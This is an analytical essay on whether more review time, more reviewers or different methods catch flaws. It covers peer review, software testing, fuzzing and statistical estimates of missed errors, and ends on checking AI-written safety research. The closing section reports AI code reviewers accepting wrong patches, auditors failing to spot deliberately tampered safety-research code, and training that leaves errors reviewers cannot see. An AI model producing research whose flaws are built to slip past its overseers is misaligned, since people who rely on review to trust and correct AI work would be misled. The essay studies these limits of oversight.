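Black and colleagues reported in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1998 that the quality of reviews for the British Medical Journal rose with the time reviewers spent, up to about three hours, but not beyond that. Editors and authors rated the reviews, according to an early account in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*. Reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics scored somewhat higher, and older reviewers scored lower.

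The reviewers chose their own hours, so we can't conclude that a fourth hour adds nothing. One person may take five hours because they are thorough, and another because they don't know the subject. If enough of the long reviews come from people who don't know the subject, long reviews will look no better than three-hour ones even if every reviewer would have improved with more time. An editor could settle this by assigning the hours at random. The ratings also covered the whole review, so they don't measure how many errors anybody found.

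Other trials did count errors. Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, and none commented on more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number found. A group of reviewers who did not know they were in a study did about as well as the rest.

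Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 BMJ reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. These reviewers also chose how long to spend. They averaged a little under two hours, according to figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, so most of them probably stopped before three hours, and we don't know what they would have found in ten.

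The reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments by chance. Over 60 percent of those who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with less than 40 percent of the others, who also found fewer errors overall. Editors therefore get the most reassuring reports from the reviewers who noticed the fewest errors, the same problem as with the readers who were satisfied with Voevodsky's lemma.

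Schroter and colleagues set out to test training by giving some reviewers a workshop and others a package to study at home, but neither helped much. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve people's ability to detect errors. Wheeler had hoped for more from training people on examples of underhanded code. That might still work, since a missing comma is a more specific target than a weakness in the design of a clinical trial, but I would not count on a short course.

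Studies of software give a rough idea of how many more defects people find when they take more time. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, summarise several. In one, by Kemerer and Paulk, people who read code at under 200 lines an hour found between 56 and 66 percent of the defects, while those who read at over 800 lines an hour found about 30 percent. In another, by Biffl and Halling, a single inspector found 18 percent of the defects after four hours and 21 percent after six.

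### More people for the same time

Mäntylä and Itkonen studied whether ten hours of testing are better spent by one person or by several. They planted 24 defects in a part of the text editor jEdit that already had some real ones. In the first year, 79 students each tested that part for two hours in a classroom. A year later, another 51 tested it in their own time with no time limit, and took 9.9 hours on average.

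In Mäntylä and Itkonen's study, a two-hour tester found 7.6 defects on average, and a student with unlimited time found 11.3. They then pooled the results of five randomly chosen two-hour testers who had not communicated with each other, and these five found 19.3 different defects in ten hours total. Another eight hours of one person's time therefore added about four defects, while the same hours split among four more people added about 12.

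Some of that difference may come from how the experiment was run. The two groups were different classes in different years. The students with unlimited time worked unsupervised and reported their own hours, and some may have dawdled. A group had much less advantage in Biffl and Halling's data. Three inspectors found 22.5 percent of the defects in two hours each, while one inspector found 21 percent in six. Mäntylä and Itkonen object that those inspectors had no two-hour limit. The researchers counted what each had found after two hours, whereas people with a deadline may look first for defects that are quick to find.

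In an earlier paper, *How many individuals to use in a QA task*, Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl found that the best number of people for a fixed budget of hours depends on the size of the budget and on how each defect's chance of detection changes over time. For example, if a flaw takes six hours of study to understand, no number of reviewers working two hours each will find it. The people who checked the Kepler proof could not have replaced their three years of seminars with an afternoon's work by a thousand volunteers.

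Larger groups of testers also produce more mistaken reports, which somebody has to sort through. Excluding duplicates, about 18 percent of the findings from a single two-hour tester were invalid. The figure was 31 percent with five testers and 40 percent with ten. People tend to report the same real defects but different imaginary ones.

Each added tester found fewer new defects on average, but after 40 people had tested for two hours each, one more still found an average of 0.3 new defects. This was because many of the defects on the list had been found by only one or two people. The result could be an argument for hiring more testers, and it also suggests that some defects had not been found yet.

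Companies can recruit many more reviewers through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they report. Maillart and colleagues, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same program falls quickly, and that larger rewards can hardly make up for this. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to newly launched bounties, where the easy bugs haven't been found yet. An old bounty may have thousands of registered researchers but very few still looking for bugs, a problem similar to Marquess's complaint about published code that nobody reads.

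### Why a second reader misses what the first one missed

If each reviewer has an even chance of missing a flaw, and their misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss it 25 percent of the time and five will all miss it about 3 percent of the time. Reviewers do worse in practice. In an experiment by Wood and colleagues that Mäntylä and Itkonen describe, a single tester found 56.5 percent of the defects on average. If testers' misses were independent, two would have found 81 percent between them, but they found 73 percent.

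The best-known test of independence studied programmers rather than reviewers. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side and the system uses the majority answer, so a mistake in one version does no harm if the others are right. Engineers were already using pairs of independently written programs in the Airbus A310's flap controls and on Swedish railways, and they calculated reliability assuming that the versions would fail independently.

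In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on another million tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

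Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if each program had failed independently at its own rate. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, and about half of these involved more than one program. Four students had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but with rounding it sometimes does. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle at one of them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The students with these faults had not copied from each other, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. The most experienced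 programmer in the group had several of them.

There are two likely explanations. One is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about what they had found difficult. The other is that debugging and the 200 tests had already removed the careless, individual slips, so a larger share of the remaining faults were shared misunderstandings. The same should happen with reviews, because the first reviewer removes the flaws that most people would notice and leaves the second with flaws that are harder to find.

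Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original paper had concluded that extra versions may still help, but by less than the usual calculation suggests, and that the result might not carry over to other kinds of program. After a longer study of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) thought that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent shared failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that the subject has come up again because AI models can now write extra versions cheaply.

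### The arithmetic of shared misses

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in theory why independently written programs would fail together. Their reasoning applies equally to reviewers. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular flaw, which is higher for harder flaws. Then n reviewers working separately will all miss that flaw with probability θⁿ. The share of all flaws that everybody misses is the average of θⁿ over the flaws, written E[θⁿ].

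The usual calculation does these steps in the wrong order. It averages the flaws first, to get E[θ], and then raises the average to the power n. But

E[θⁿ] ≥ (E[θ])ⁿ

and for two or more reviewers the two sides are equal only if every flaw is equally hard to find. For two reviewers the gap is easy to work out, because E[θ²] is (E[θ])² plus the variance of θ. The more the flaws differ in difficulty, the more often both reviewers miss the same ones.

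Suppose reviewers miss half the flaws in a program with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9. A typical reviewer then finds half of them. The usual calculation says that five reviewers will all miss 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent. The true figure is

(0.1⁵ + 0.9⁵) / 2 = (0.00001 + 0.59049) / 2

or 29.5 percent. The reviewers have found practically all the easy flaws and about two in five of the hard ones. They would need 27 people to get the figure down to the 3.1 percent that they expected from five.

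The reviewers in this example don't talk to each other or copy each other's work, and they all went to different universities, but they still miss the same flaws. Keeping reviewers apart, as journals and audit firms often do, stops them from passing mistaken ideas to each other but doesn't make a hard flaw easier to find.

Flaws do differ in this way. Mäntylä and Itkonen report Fry and Weimer's finding that people reading code notice an unnecessary statement more than five times as often as a missing one. The flaws in OpenSSL and OpenBSD were each a missing check.

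### A different method

A second reviewer adds more if they find different things difficult. Take the same program, and suppose that another method misses the first half of the flaws with probability 0.9 and the second half with probability 0.1. On its own, this method finds half of the flaws, just as the first method does. But if one reviewer uses each method, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent. Two reviewers using the same method would miss 41 percent of the flaws, and it would take 17 such reviewers to do better than the mixed pair.

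I chose those numbers to make the contrast as large as possible, and two methods will rarely be such perfect opposites. The underhanded voting programs are a fairly close example, because compiler warnings caught both of the judges' favourites.

Methods with different names may still have the same weaknesses. In the experiment by Wood and colleagues, two testers who used the same technique found 72.1 percent of the defects between them, about 16 percentage points more than one tester alone. Two who used different techniques found 74.8 percent, a further gain of fewer than three points. The testers may have relied mainly on their own understanding of the program, whichever technique they were supposed to be using.

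Biffl and Halling found that for teams of fewer than five inspectors, adding another person was more useful than varying how they inspected. With five or more, variety was more useful, and for teams of eight or more the difference was statistically significant, although only by a lenient standard. This makes sense because a larger team has already found most of the easy flaws that an extra inspector would catch.

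### More effort from an AI reviewer

An experimenter can directly set how much effort an AI reviewer makes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three of Anthropic's models the same 90 patches (small changes to a program) at low, medium and high effort. AI agents had written the patches to fix problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests. By a stricter set, partly corrected by hand, 55 were wrong and 35 were right. The models could read and run the code but could not see the tests.

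Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three models, accepted 37 of the 55 wrong patches (67 percent) at low effort, 26 at medium and 25 (45 percent) at high. It rejected only two of the correct patches at each setting. The two smaller models also improved from low to high effort, but most of their gain in accuracy came between medium and high.

The effort settings are not evenly spaced, which makes the levelling-off for Opus less striking. Going from low to medium more than doubled the average cost of a review, from 4.4 cents to 9.5, while going from medium to high raised it by only about a quarter, to 12 cents. The study did not test the model's two further effort settings.

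Even so, effort mattered much less than which patch the model was reviewing. In a comparison of Opus at medium effort with Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, at high effort, the choice of patch explained 56 percent of the variation in what they caught, compared with 5 percent for the choice of model and setting. We would expect this if θ varied widely from patch to patch. A second run of the same model also seems to add very little. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time, though with so few repeats the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16 percent.

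A second model added somewhat more. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three models, rejected 27 at high effort. Both rejected the same 22, so together they caught 34 and missed 21. If their misses had been independent, we would expect both to miss about 13. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents should take over most reviewing from people, and suggests using several agents, perhaps based on different models, to catch what one misses. He concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw that models of the same family tend to write. Opus and Haiku are from the same family, and a model from another company might have shared fewer of their misses.

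Having seen the correct answer before did not help Opus either. In many cases, it could reproduce much of the official repair from memory when given only a description of the problem. At medium effort, it accepted 64 percent of the wrong patches for problems whose repair it could reproduce in full, and 27 percent where it could reproduce only part. It may have compared each patch with the memorized repair and accepted anything similar, though the wrong patches for fully memorized problems may also have been harder to judge. The Pvote reviewers also grew more confident as the code became familiar.

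Across all three models, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch. In 111 of them, the model described the defect that made the patch wrong, so more time would not have helped it find the defect. It accepted the patch because it had judged, perhaps correctly, that the defect did not matter.

For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test checks something that the original problem report may not have required, so a programmer could reasonably defend a patch that fails it. When Shen and colleagues left those 32 out, they could no longer show that high effort beat low effort for any of the models, partly because only 23 wrong patches remained. The report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches, and Opus accepted two of them at low effort and one at the higher settings. The reviewer's true failure rate may therefore be much lower than 45 percent. However, Opus itself judged which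 patches were open to dispute, and no person checked its judgement.

Shen develops a tool that uses AI models to review code, and Zhang is at the same company. They disclosed this, published most of their data and registered the plan for the Opus experiment in advance. If anything, the main result is awkward for them, because they conclude that none of the settings is a strong barrier to wrong patches.

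## Can a ceiling be told apart from a very slow search?

When Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the Django patches, it accepted 26 wrong ones at medium effort and 25 at high effort. We would expect such a small gain if the model had reached its ceiling, but also if it could find the flaws in those 25 with far more effort than anyone has tried.

### Two curves that meet at 100 hours

If a reviewer never tires, a flaw with detection rate r has probability e^(−rT) of escaping T hours of review. In a program with many flaws, the share still unfound after T hours, S(T), is the average of this probability over all the flaws, so it depends on how much their detection rates differ.

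In a ceiling model, a share π of the flaws has a detection rate of zero, and the rest all have the same rate, λ:

S(T) = π + (1 − π)e^(−λT)

In a slow-search model, every flaw has a rate above zero, but some rates are tiny. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, then

S(T) = (b/(b + T))^a

where a and b set the shape of the distribution. The average rate is a/b, and when a is less than 1, many flaws have rates very close to zero.

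The table uses invented numbers: π = 0.3 and λ = 0.05 for the ceiling model, a = 0.441 and b = 7.25 for the slow search.

| Hours of review | Unfound with a ceiling | Unfound with a slow search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 68% |
| 20 | 56% | 56% |
| 50 | 36% | 40% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 200 | 30% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 11% |

For the first 100 hours, the curves stay within about five percentage points of each other. In an experiment with 24 planted defects, like the one on jEdit, that gap is about one defect, which could easily be luck. After that, the reviewer with a ceiling will find almost nothing more, while the other needs about 410 more hours to find half of the remaining defects.

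In the slow-search model, a reviewer who stays equally alert still finds flaws less and less often, because the easy ones are found first. A falling number of finds is therefore not evidence of a ceiling or of tiredness.

With several hundred flaws, an experimenter could probably separate these two curves within 100 hours. But other slow searches are even harder to distinguish from a ceiling. Suppose 70 percent of the flaws have a rate of 0.05, as before, and the other 30 percent have a rate of 0.0001 instead of zero, so each takes 10,000 hours to find on average. After 100 hours, 30.2 percent of the flaws are still unfound, compared with 30.5 percent in the ceiling model. For any ceiling and any length of experiment, some rate above zero is low enough to give practically the same results, so observation can show that a detection rate is very low but not that it is zero.

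### Patients who never relapse

Statisticians who study cancer have the same problem. Some patients are cured and others will relapse later, but on the day a study ends, both groups are well. Since the 1940s, they have used "cure models" to estimate how many patients are in each group. The standard version, given in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), has the same form as the ceiling model, with cured patients in place of flaws that nobody will find.

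A cure model gives a reliable answer only if the study lasts long enough for nearly all the uncured patients to relapse. Otherwise, cured and uncured patients are "observationally indistinguishable", in the tutorial's words. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with 261 leukaemia patients followed for up to 7.3 years. About a third were still alive and free of relapse at the end, and nobody had relapsed or died after 4.6 years. Models with a cured group fitted these data clearly better than models without one. When the researchers cut the data off at one year, the relapse-free survival curve was still falling, with no sign of levelling out.

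A level stretch can also mislead. In a trial of 48 transplant patients, the first year of data supported a cure model, but 1.6 years of data did not. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues suspect that the later data were less reliable, because the trial actively monitored patients for only a year. They also cite a study of six cancer trials in which early estimates of average survival sometimes differed considerably from later ones, in no predictable direction.

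In *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) warn that short studies often overestimate the share of patients cured. They give formulas for how much longer a study needs to run. One approach is to wait until only a small, agreed share of the uncured patients have yet to relapse. If we apply this to the ceiling model above with a 1 percent share, the required time is 92 hours, so a 100-hour review would be long enough.

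But this calculation assumes that the ceiling model is right. If the slow-search model is right, a reviewer who stops at 100 hours will miss a further 19 percent of the flaws they could have found by 1,000 hours. A strict test doesn't help either, because in both models a findable flaw can take any length of time to find, so no review is certain to be long enough. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) proposes testing for "practically" sufficient follow-up instead, which allows a few uncured patients to remain.

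Doctors also know something about the disease, so Mudunkotuwa and colleagues tell statisticians to ask clinicians whether a cure is plausible before looking at any curve. The strongest evidence for ceilings in checking also comes from knowledge of the problem itself. We know, without having to observe reviewers for a long time, that rereading the source of Thompson's login program would never reveal the sabotage, because the sabotage isn't in that source.

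### What the Pvote reviewers' failure can show

We have no such knowledge about the hard bug in Pvote. We know only that the reviewers read the 100 lines containing it and did not find it in 20 or 33 hours.

Suppose the searchers had the same chance of finding the flaw in every hour. At a detection rate of r per hour, they would miss it for 20 hours with probability e^(−20r), which is 5 percent when r is 0.15. At any higher rate, the probability would be below 5 percent, so 0.15 finds per hour is a 95 percent upper limit. If they searched for 33 hours without finding it, the limit would be 0.09.

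If the rate r is constant, the average search takes 1/r hours. The reviewers' failure is therefore compatible with a bug that takes only about 7 hours to find on average, or 11 if they spent 33 hours looking. It is also compatible with much longer searches. If the average was 29 hours, they had an even chance of missing the bug in 20 hours. A rate of zero fits perfectly. So we can't tell from the experiment whether the bug takes a day or two of work to find or whether these reviewers would never have found it.

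The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, because the reviewers said they had grown tired and overconfident. If this made half of their 20 hours useless, only ten hours count and the upper limit doubles to 0.30 per hour, which means an average search of just over three hours. A bug that survived the review could then still be quite easy for a fresh reader to find.

Fatigue and familiarity can create a ceiling even for a bug the reviewer is able to find. If the rate of finding it decays as r₀e^(−kT), the chance of never finding it is e^(−r₀/k), which is always above zero. Rest or a new reader might remove that ceiling, but neither would help with a bug that everyone misreads.

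Adding up different people's hours can also be misleading. If one reviewer could have found the bug in ten hours and the others never would have, the result depends on how long that one person worked, not on the total.

More searching could have narrowed the range. Financial Cryptography (2013) relayed Wagner's invitation to look for the bug, but nobody can calculate a new limit without a record of the hours volunteers spent searching.

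### The errors that nobody can cite

Historical cases can't settle the question either. Somebody eventually found every accidental error we can cite, from the flaw in Kempe's proof to the bug in OpenBSD, so none of them proves a permanent limit exists. If there are flaws that nobody can find, they are still in the programs and proofs and missing from any list of known errors.

The list is misleading in the other direction too, because errors caught quickly rarely become well known. We can't work out the typical detection rate from a list that leaves out both those errors and the flaws nobody has found.

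Complete records of bug reports would help with the flaws found quickly but not with those nobody has found. *Estimating the number of distinct faults in a program* (The Shape of Code, 2018) argues that most estimates of the faults remaining in a program are nonsense, partly because the dates when each fault was first found contain too little information to choose between the usual models.

When a new method finds a flaw, it also ends the test of the old method. Once an AI model had found the SACK flaw and OpenBSD had repaired it, we could no longer learn whether human readers would eventually have found it. A medical study has the same problem when a patient moves abroad while still well. The discovery proves that some evaluator could find the flaw, but human readers' detection rate may still have been zero.

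Planted flaws stay on record even if no reviewer finds them, which is the only reason we know about Pvote's hard bug.

### Estimating the number of missed flaws

Planting flaws can also help estimate how many accidental ones are left. Suppose a tester finds 10 out of 20 planted bugs, and 15 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the tester has found half of both, so there were 30 real bugs to begin with. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, credit this idea to Mills. They also report an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones. If the tester had found only a quarter of the real bugs, there would have been 60 to begin with, not 30.

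*Seeded Faults and Their Locations Design* likewise describes planting "representative" faults as the key difficulty. This is a particular problem when looking for a ceiling, because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of. If they share a blind spot with the reviewers, their planted flaws won't test it.

The other approach, capture–recapture, comes from wildlife research. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. With reviewers, a flaw that two people find independently counts as a recapture. If they find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

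N = n₁n₂/m

If one reviewer finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so an estimated five remain unfound.

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each of two reviewers has a 10% chance of missing each of the 50 easy ones and a 90% chance of missing each of the 50 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 50 flaws, and 41 of these are on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of 50 × 50/41, or about 61 flaws. The reviewers have found 59 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about two, when they had actually missed 41.

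If the reviewers had no chance of finding the hard half, the formula would give an even more reassuring result. The lists would contain only easy flaws, so the estimate would be 50, the number of flaws the reviewers were able to find. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size (2021)* explicitly assumes that individuals of every kind have some chance of appearing on both lists, which is not true of flaws beyond a ceiling.

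Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on data from NASA professionals who had inspected requirements documents with known defects. One document, a 17-page description of a cash machine, had 29 defects. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also concluded that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and proposed correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. The estimates may be even further below the true number than these tests show, at least where the defects were accidental, because the count of known defects leaves out any that nobody has found.

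Briand and colleagues recommended using at least four inspectors and a version of capture-recapture that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Most later evaluations recommended the same version, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. But this version can't remove the basic problem that very different hidden populations can fit the same data equally well when the chances of capture vary, as Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) show in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*. Animals that are nearly impossible to catch hardly ever appear in the sample, so the sample contains almost no information about how many there are.

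They instead estimate only the number of individuals whose chance of capture is above a chosen threshold. A review team could similarly report how many flaws it had missed among those it had at least a 10 percent chance of finding. In the slow-search model, about 13 percent of all flaws would be below this threshold in a 100-hour review, so the report would not cover them. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity (2024)* describes a more flexible way to estimate the whole population. The method still needs an assumption about the individuals on no list, but researchers can vary that assumption to see how much the estimate changes.

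These methods are most useful when two good reviewers find almost entirely different flaws, which means many more are probably left. If the reviewers find the same flaws, they may have found nearly everything, or they may have the same ceiling.

### The rising price of the next bug

Fuzzing is a good way to study very long searches, because a fuzzer can run without a break and a researcher can count everything it tries. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines. But finding more bugs in the same time took far more machines, because each new bug required multiplying their number by some factor.

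In their example, a company stops finding new bugs with 25,000 machines. It then runs its fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five more critical bugs. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month has at most about a 15 percent chance of finding another. To find five more, the attacker might need 250 million machines.

A very slow search can look like a ceiling if detection rates vary enormously. In one of Böhme and Falk's simulations, the chance of finding a bug with one machine was 2^(−X), where X was a random number between 0 and 32, so the chance ranged from almost certain to about one in four billion. Each doubling of the number of machines then brings roughly another 1/32 of the bugs within reach. The fuzzer could eventually find every bug, but someone who watches it for a month may see no progress.

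The fuzzer's progress can also speed up again. On the program libxml2, the amount of code the fuzzer had reached began to rise unexpectedly fast. Böhme and Falk kept it running for three months and saw two distinct phases of growth. If they had extrapolated from the first phase alone, they would have underestimated how much code the fuzzer reached later.

The pattern was observed in certain fuzzers and need not hold in general. It fails if all the bugs are equally hard to find, or if only one is left. Böhme and Falk estimated the results for millions of machines by dividing the recorded times from ordinary runs, which optimistically assumes that twice as many machines would do everything twice as fast. For actual vulnerabilities, they had only 25 programs with known examples. Human reviewers also learn as they work, so their detection rates may not be spread out in the same way.

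Practitioners who read the results pointed out that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed. One said that a better way of generating inputs can reduce the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. Random changes to videos would almost never have triggered FFmpeg's flaw, but somebody who suspected the problem could build a video to trigger it.

### When a slow search is a ceiling in practice

*Microsoft's Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* treats whether to keep fuzzing as a business question, comparing the cost of more fuzzing with the cost of repairing the vulnerabilities it would have prevented. The same comparison works for human reviewers. If an hour of review costs c, reviewers detect a flaw at a rate of r per hour, and finding it would save V, another hour is worth paying for only if rV is greater than c.

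If an hour of checking costs $100 and the chance of finding the flaw is 0.0001 per hour, finding it costs $1 million on average. That is a ceiling in practice for a company that would lose $50,000 if the flaw did damage. A bank that could lose $100 million should keep paying for checks if it has reason to think the flaw exists. A deadline can also create a practical ceiling, since a team with 200 hours has only a 2 percent chance of finding this flaw.

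A practical ceiling depends on the budget, the deadline and the stakes. If reviewing became a hundred times cheaper, the average cost would fall to $10,000, and the first company could afford the search. But cheaper reviewing makes no difference if the rate of finding the flaw is zero. A very slow search and a zero rate may look the same to a reviewer who has to decide today, but the difference matters to anyone choosing whether to pay for cheaper hours or a different method.

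### An experiment that could separate them

An experimenter could plant 100 flaws of varying difficulty, ten in each of ten programs, and assign one reviewer to each program for 200 hours. The reviewers would work short days to limit fatigue, and log their time and every flaw they found. They would know that their program contained planted flaws, but not how many, and would use all their hours even if the code looked clean. The reviews would take 2,000 hours in total, or about one work-year.

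The second hundred hours would be the most informative. Using the numbers in the table, the ceiling model predicts about 0.5 finds among the 100 flaws in that time, and the slow-search model predicts about eight. One find or none would be strong evidence against this slow search, though not against a much slower one.

Testing with many flaws gives a more precise result. If 30 flaws are left after 100 hours and the reviewers find none of them in the next 100, the flaws have gone undetected for a combined 3,000 hours. The 95 percent upper limit on their average detection rate is then 3/3,000, or 0.001 per hour. For the single hard bug in Pvote, the limit after 20 hours was 150 times as high.

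At the end, the experimenter could show each reviewer the few lines that contain a missed flaw, with enough surrounding code to understand them, and ask what, if anything, is wrong. Some of the passages should be correct, so that reviewers don't object to everything. If a reviewer missed a flaw only because there was too much code to search, they should now find it quickly. If they study ten lines for several hours and still approve them, they probably can't recognize the flaw, however long they look.

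Success would be harder to interpret, because the experimenter's question might have given the reviewer an idea they would never have had alone. Many programmers could spot the bug in binary search if somebody pointed to the addition and asked what could go wrong. To allow for this, the experimenter could randomly assign half of the reviewers to read the short passages and the other half to spend another 100 hours on the whole program. If reviewers with the passages found many of the missed flaws and those with more time found almost none, the obstacle was knowing where to look, and more hours of the same reading would be a poor way to overcome it.

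## What this means for checking research done by AI

AI companies now use AI agents for research on AI itself, and people have to decide whether to believe the results. Some of this is capabilities research, meant to make AI systems better at their tasks. Some is safety research, including alignment research, meant to make the systems do what people intend and to find out whether they will. People disagree about how much bad AI research gets through review only because reviewers are in a hurry. In both fields, giving reviewers more time would catch the errors they miss through haste, but not the ones they would miss however long they looked.

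### Is the problem only a lack of time?

Hardly anyone argues that more time alone would be enough, but several writers accept part of that view. Klowden and Tao point out that mathematicians can in principle settle any dispute over a proof by spelling it out until every step can be checked. When Edward Nelson claimed in 2011 that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, other mathematicians pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, and he withdrew the claim. But some proofs now run to more than a hundred pages, and referees don't always read every line. They rely partly on what Klowden and Tao call "smell", an experienced reader's first impression of whether an argument is sound. AI makes this impression less reliable, because developers train models to produce text that resembles correct proofs, so even a nonsensical argument can look flawless. A referee with enough time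 could still find the errors in such an argument by checking each step.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists ways to improve checking, including more time, more people, better people and large teams of AI systems. Carlsmith also takes some comfort in capabilities research having similar problems, because companies have commercial reasons to solve them and the solutions may carry over to safety research.

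But Carlsmith doubts that such methods can always make up for a lack of understanding. A huge team of casual online workers probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, even if the work were split into small tasks and AIs debated it in front of them. The workers could spend ten years learning physics, but that would make them different evaluators. More time for checking may also help less when the author is an AI. A manager who checks an employee's code for mistakes relies on knowing that the employee isn't hiding any, and reviewers often know much less about what an AI is trying to do.

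Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make the strongest case that more time for checking would not be enough. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that AI-written safety research "could survive extensive human checks" and still be catastrophically wrong, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

One of their reasons is that developers train models on human approval. Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors, and reviewers would eventually catch 90 of them but never notice the other ten. Training on the reviewers' verdicts then removes 80 of the 90 and none of the ten. The research now has only 20 errors, which is a great improvement, but half of them are invisible to the reviewers. The share of errors that they would never find has risen from 10 percent to 50 percent, although nobody has become worse at reviewing.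 (The numbers are invented.)

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might put the purpose of a secret test in the name of a file that the model being tested can read. Later, AI systems may use arguments that people can't follow at all. They also cite time pressure, since agents can produce so much research that reviewers feel they have to rush.

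These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues say that people can still catch many of current models' errors fairly easily, and there is little direct evidence about how well people check AI research when they have plenty of time. In AI-safety experiments with deliberately flawed solutions, human auditors told sound research code from tampered code only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.68 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1). They had two hours per codebase, so the result doesn't show how well they would do with unlimited time.

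Carlsmith suggests an experiment in which researchers put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't detect them at first, and see whether AI assistance helps. Researchers could also give a second group several more weeks but no assistance, to measure how much extra time alone helps.

### Mistakes that come to light in use

Suppose a company wrongly believes that a new training method makes its model better at programming. Even if no reviewer finds the mistake in the experiment, customers will notice that the model writes bad code, and the company will learn that something is wrong. The bug in binary search was discovered in the same way, when a user's program crashed, and nobody had to reread Bentley's proof.

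A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong argued that revenue ultimately tests capabilities research, whereas only fallible human judgement can test alignment research. Carlsmith makes the related point that a company can retry a training run ruined by a mistake, but may get no second chance if the mistake is in a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use.

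A safety case has to cover conditions that haven't arisen yet. A company can't safely give a model a real opportunity to cause a disaster just to see how it would behave. According to Bowkis and colleagues, researchers therefore have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the real case.

Scientists have often made bad judgements of this kind. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because people could keep testing its predictions, and nobody was relying on the aether theory to prevent a disaster in the meantime.

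A safety case can also fail when all the research in it is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that leads them all to clear the model. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5 percent. Reviewers could check every calculation in every study and still miss this risk if they didn't question the theory.

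### Safety experiments and untested claims about capabilities

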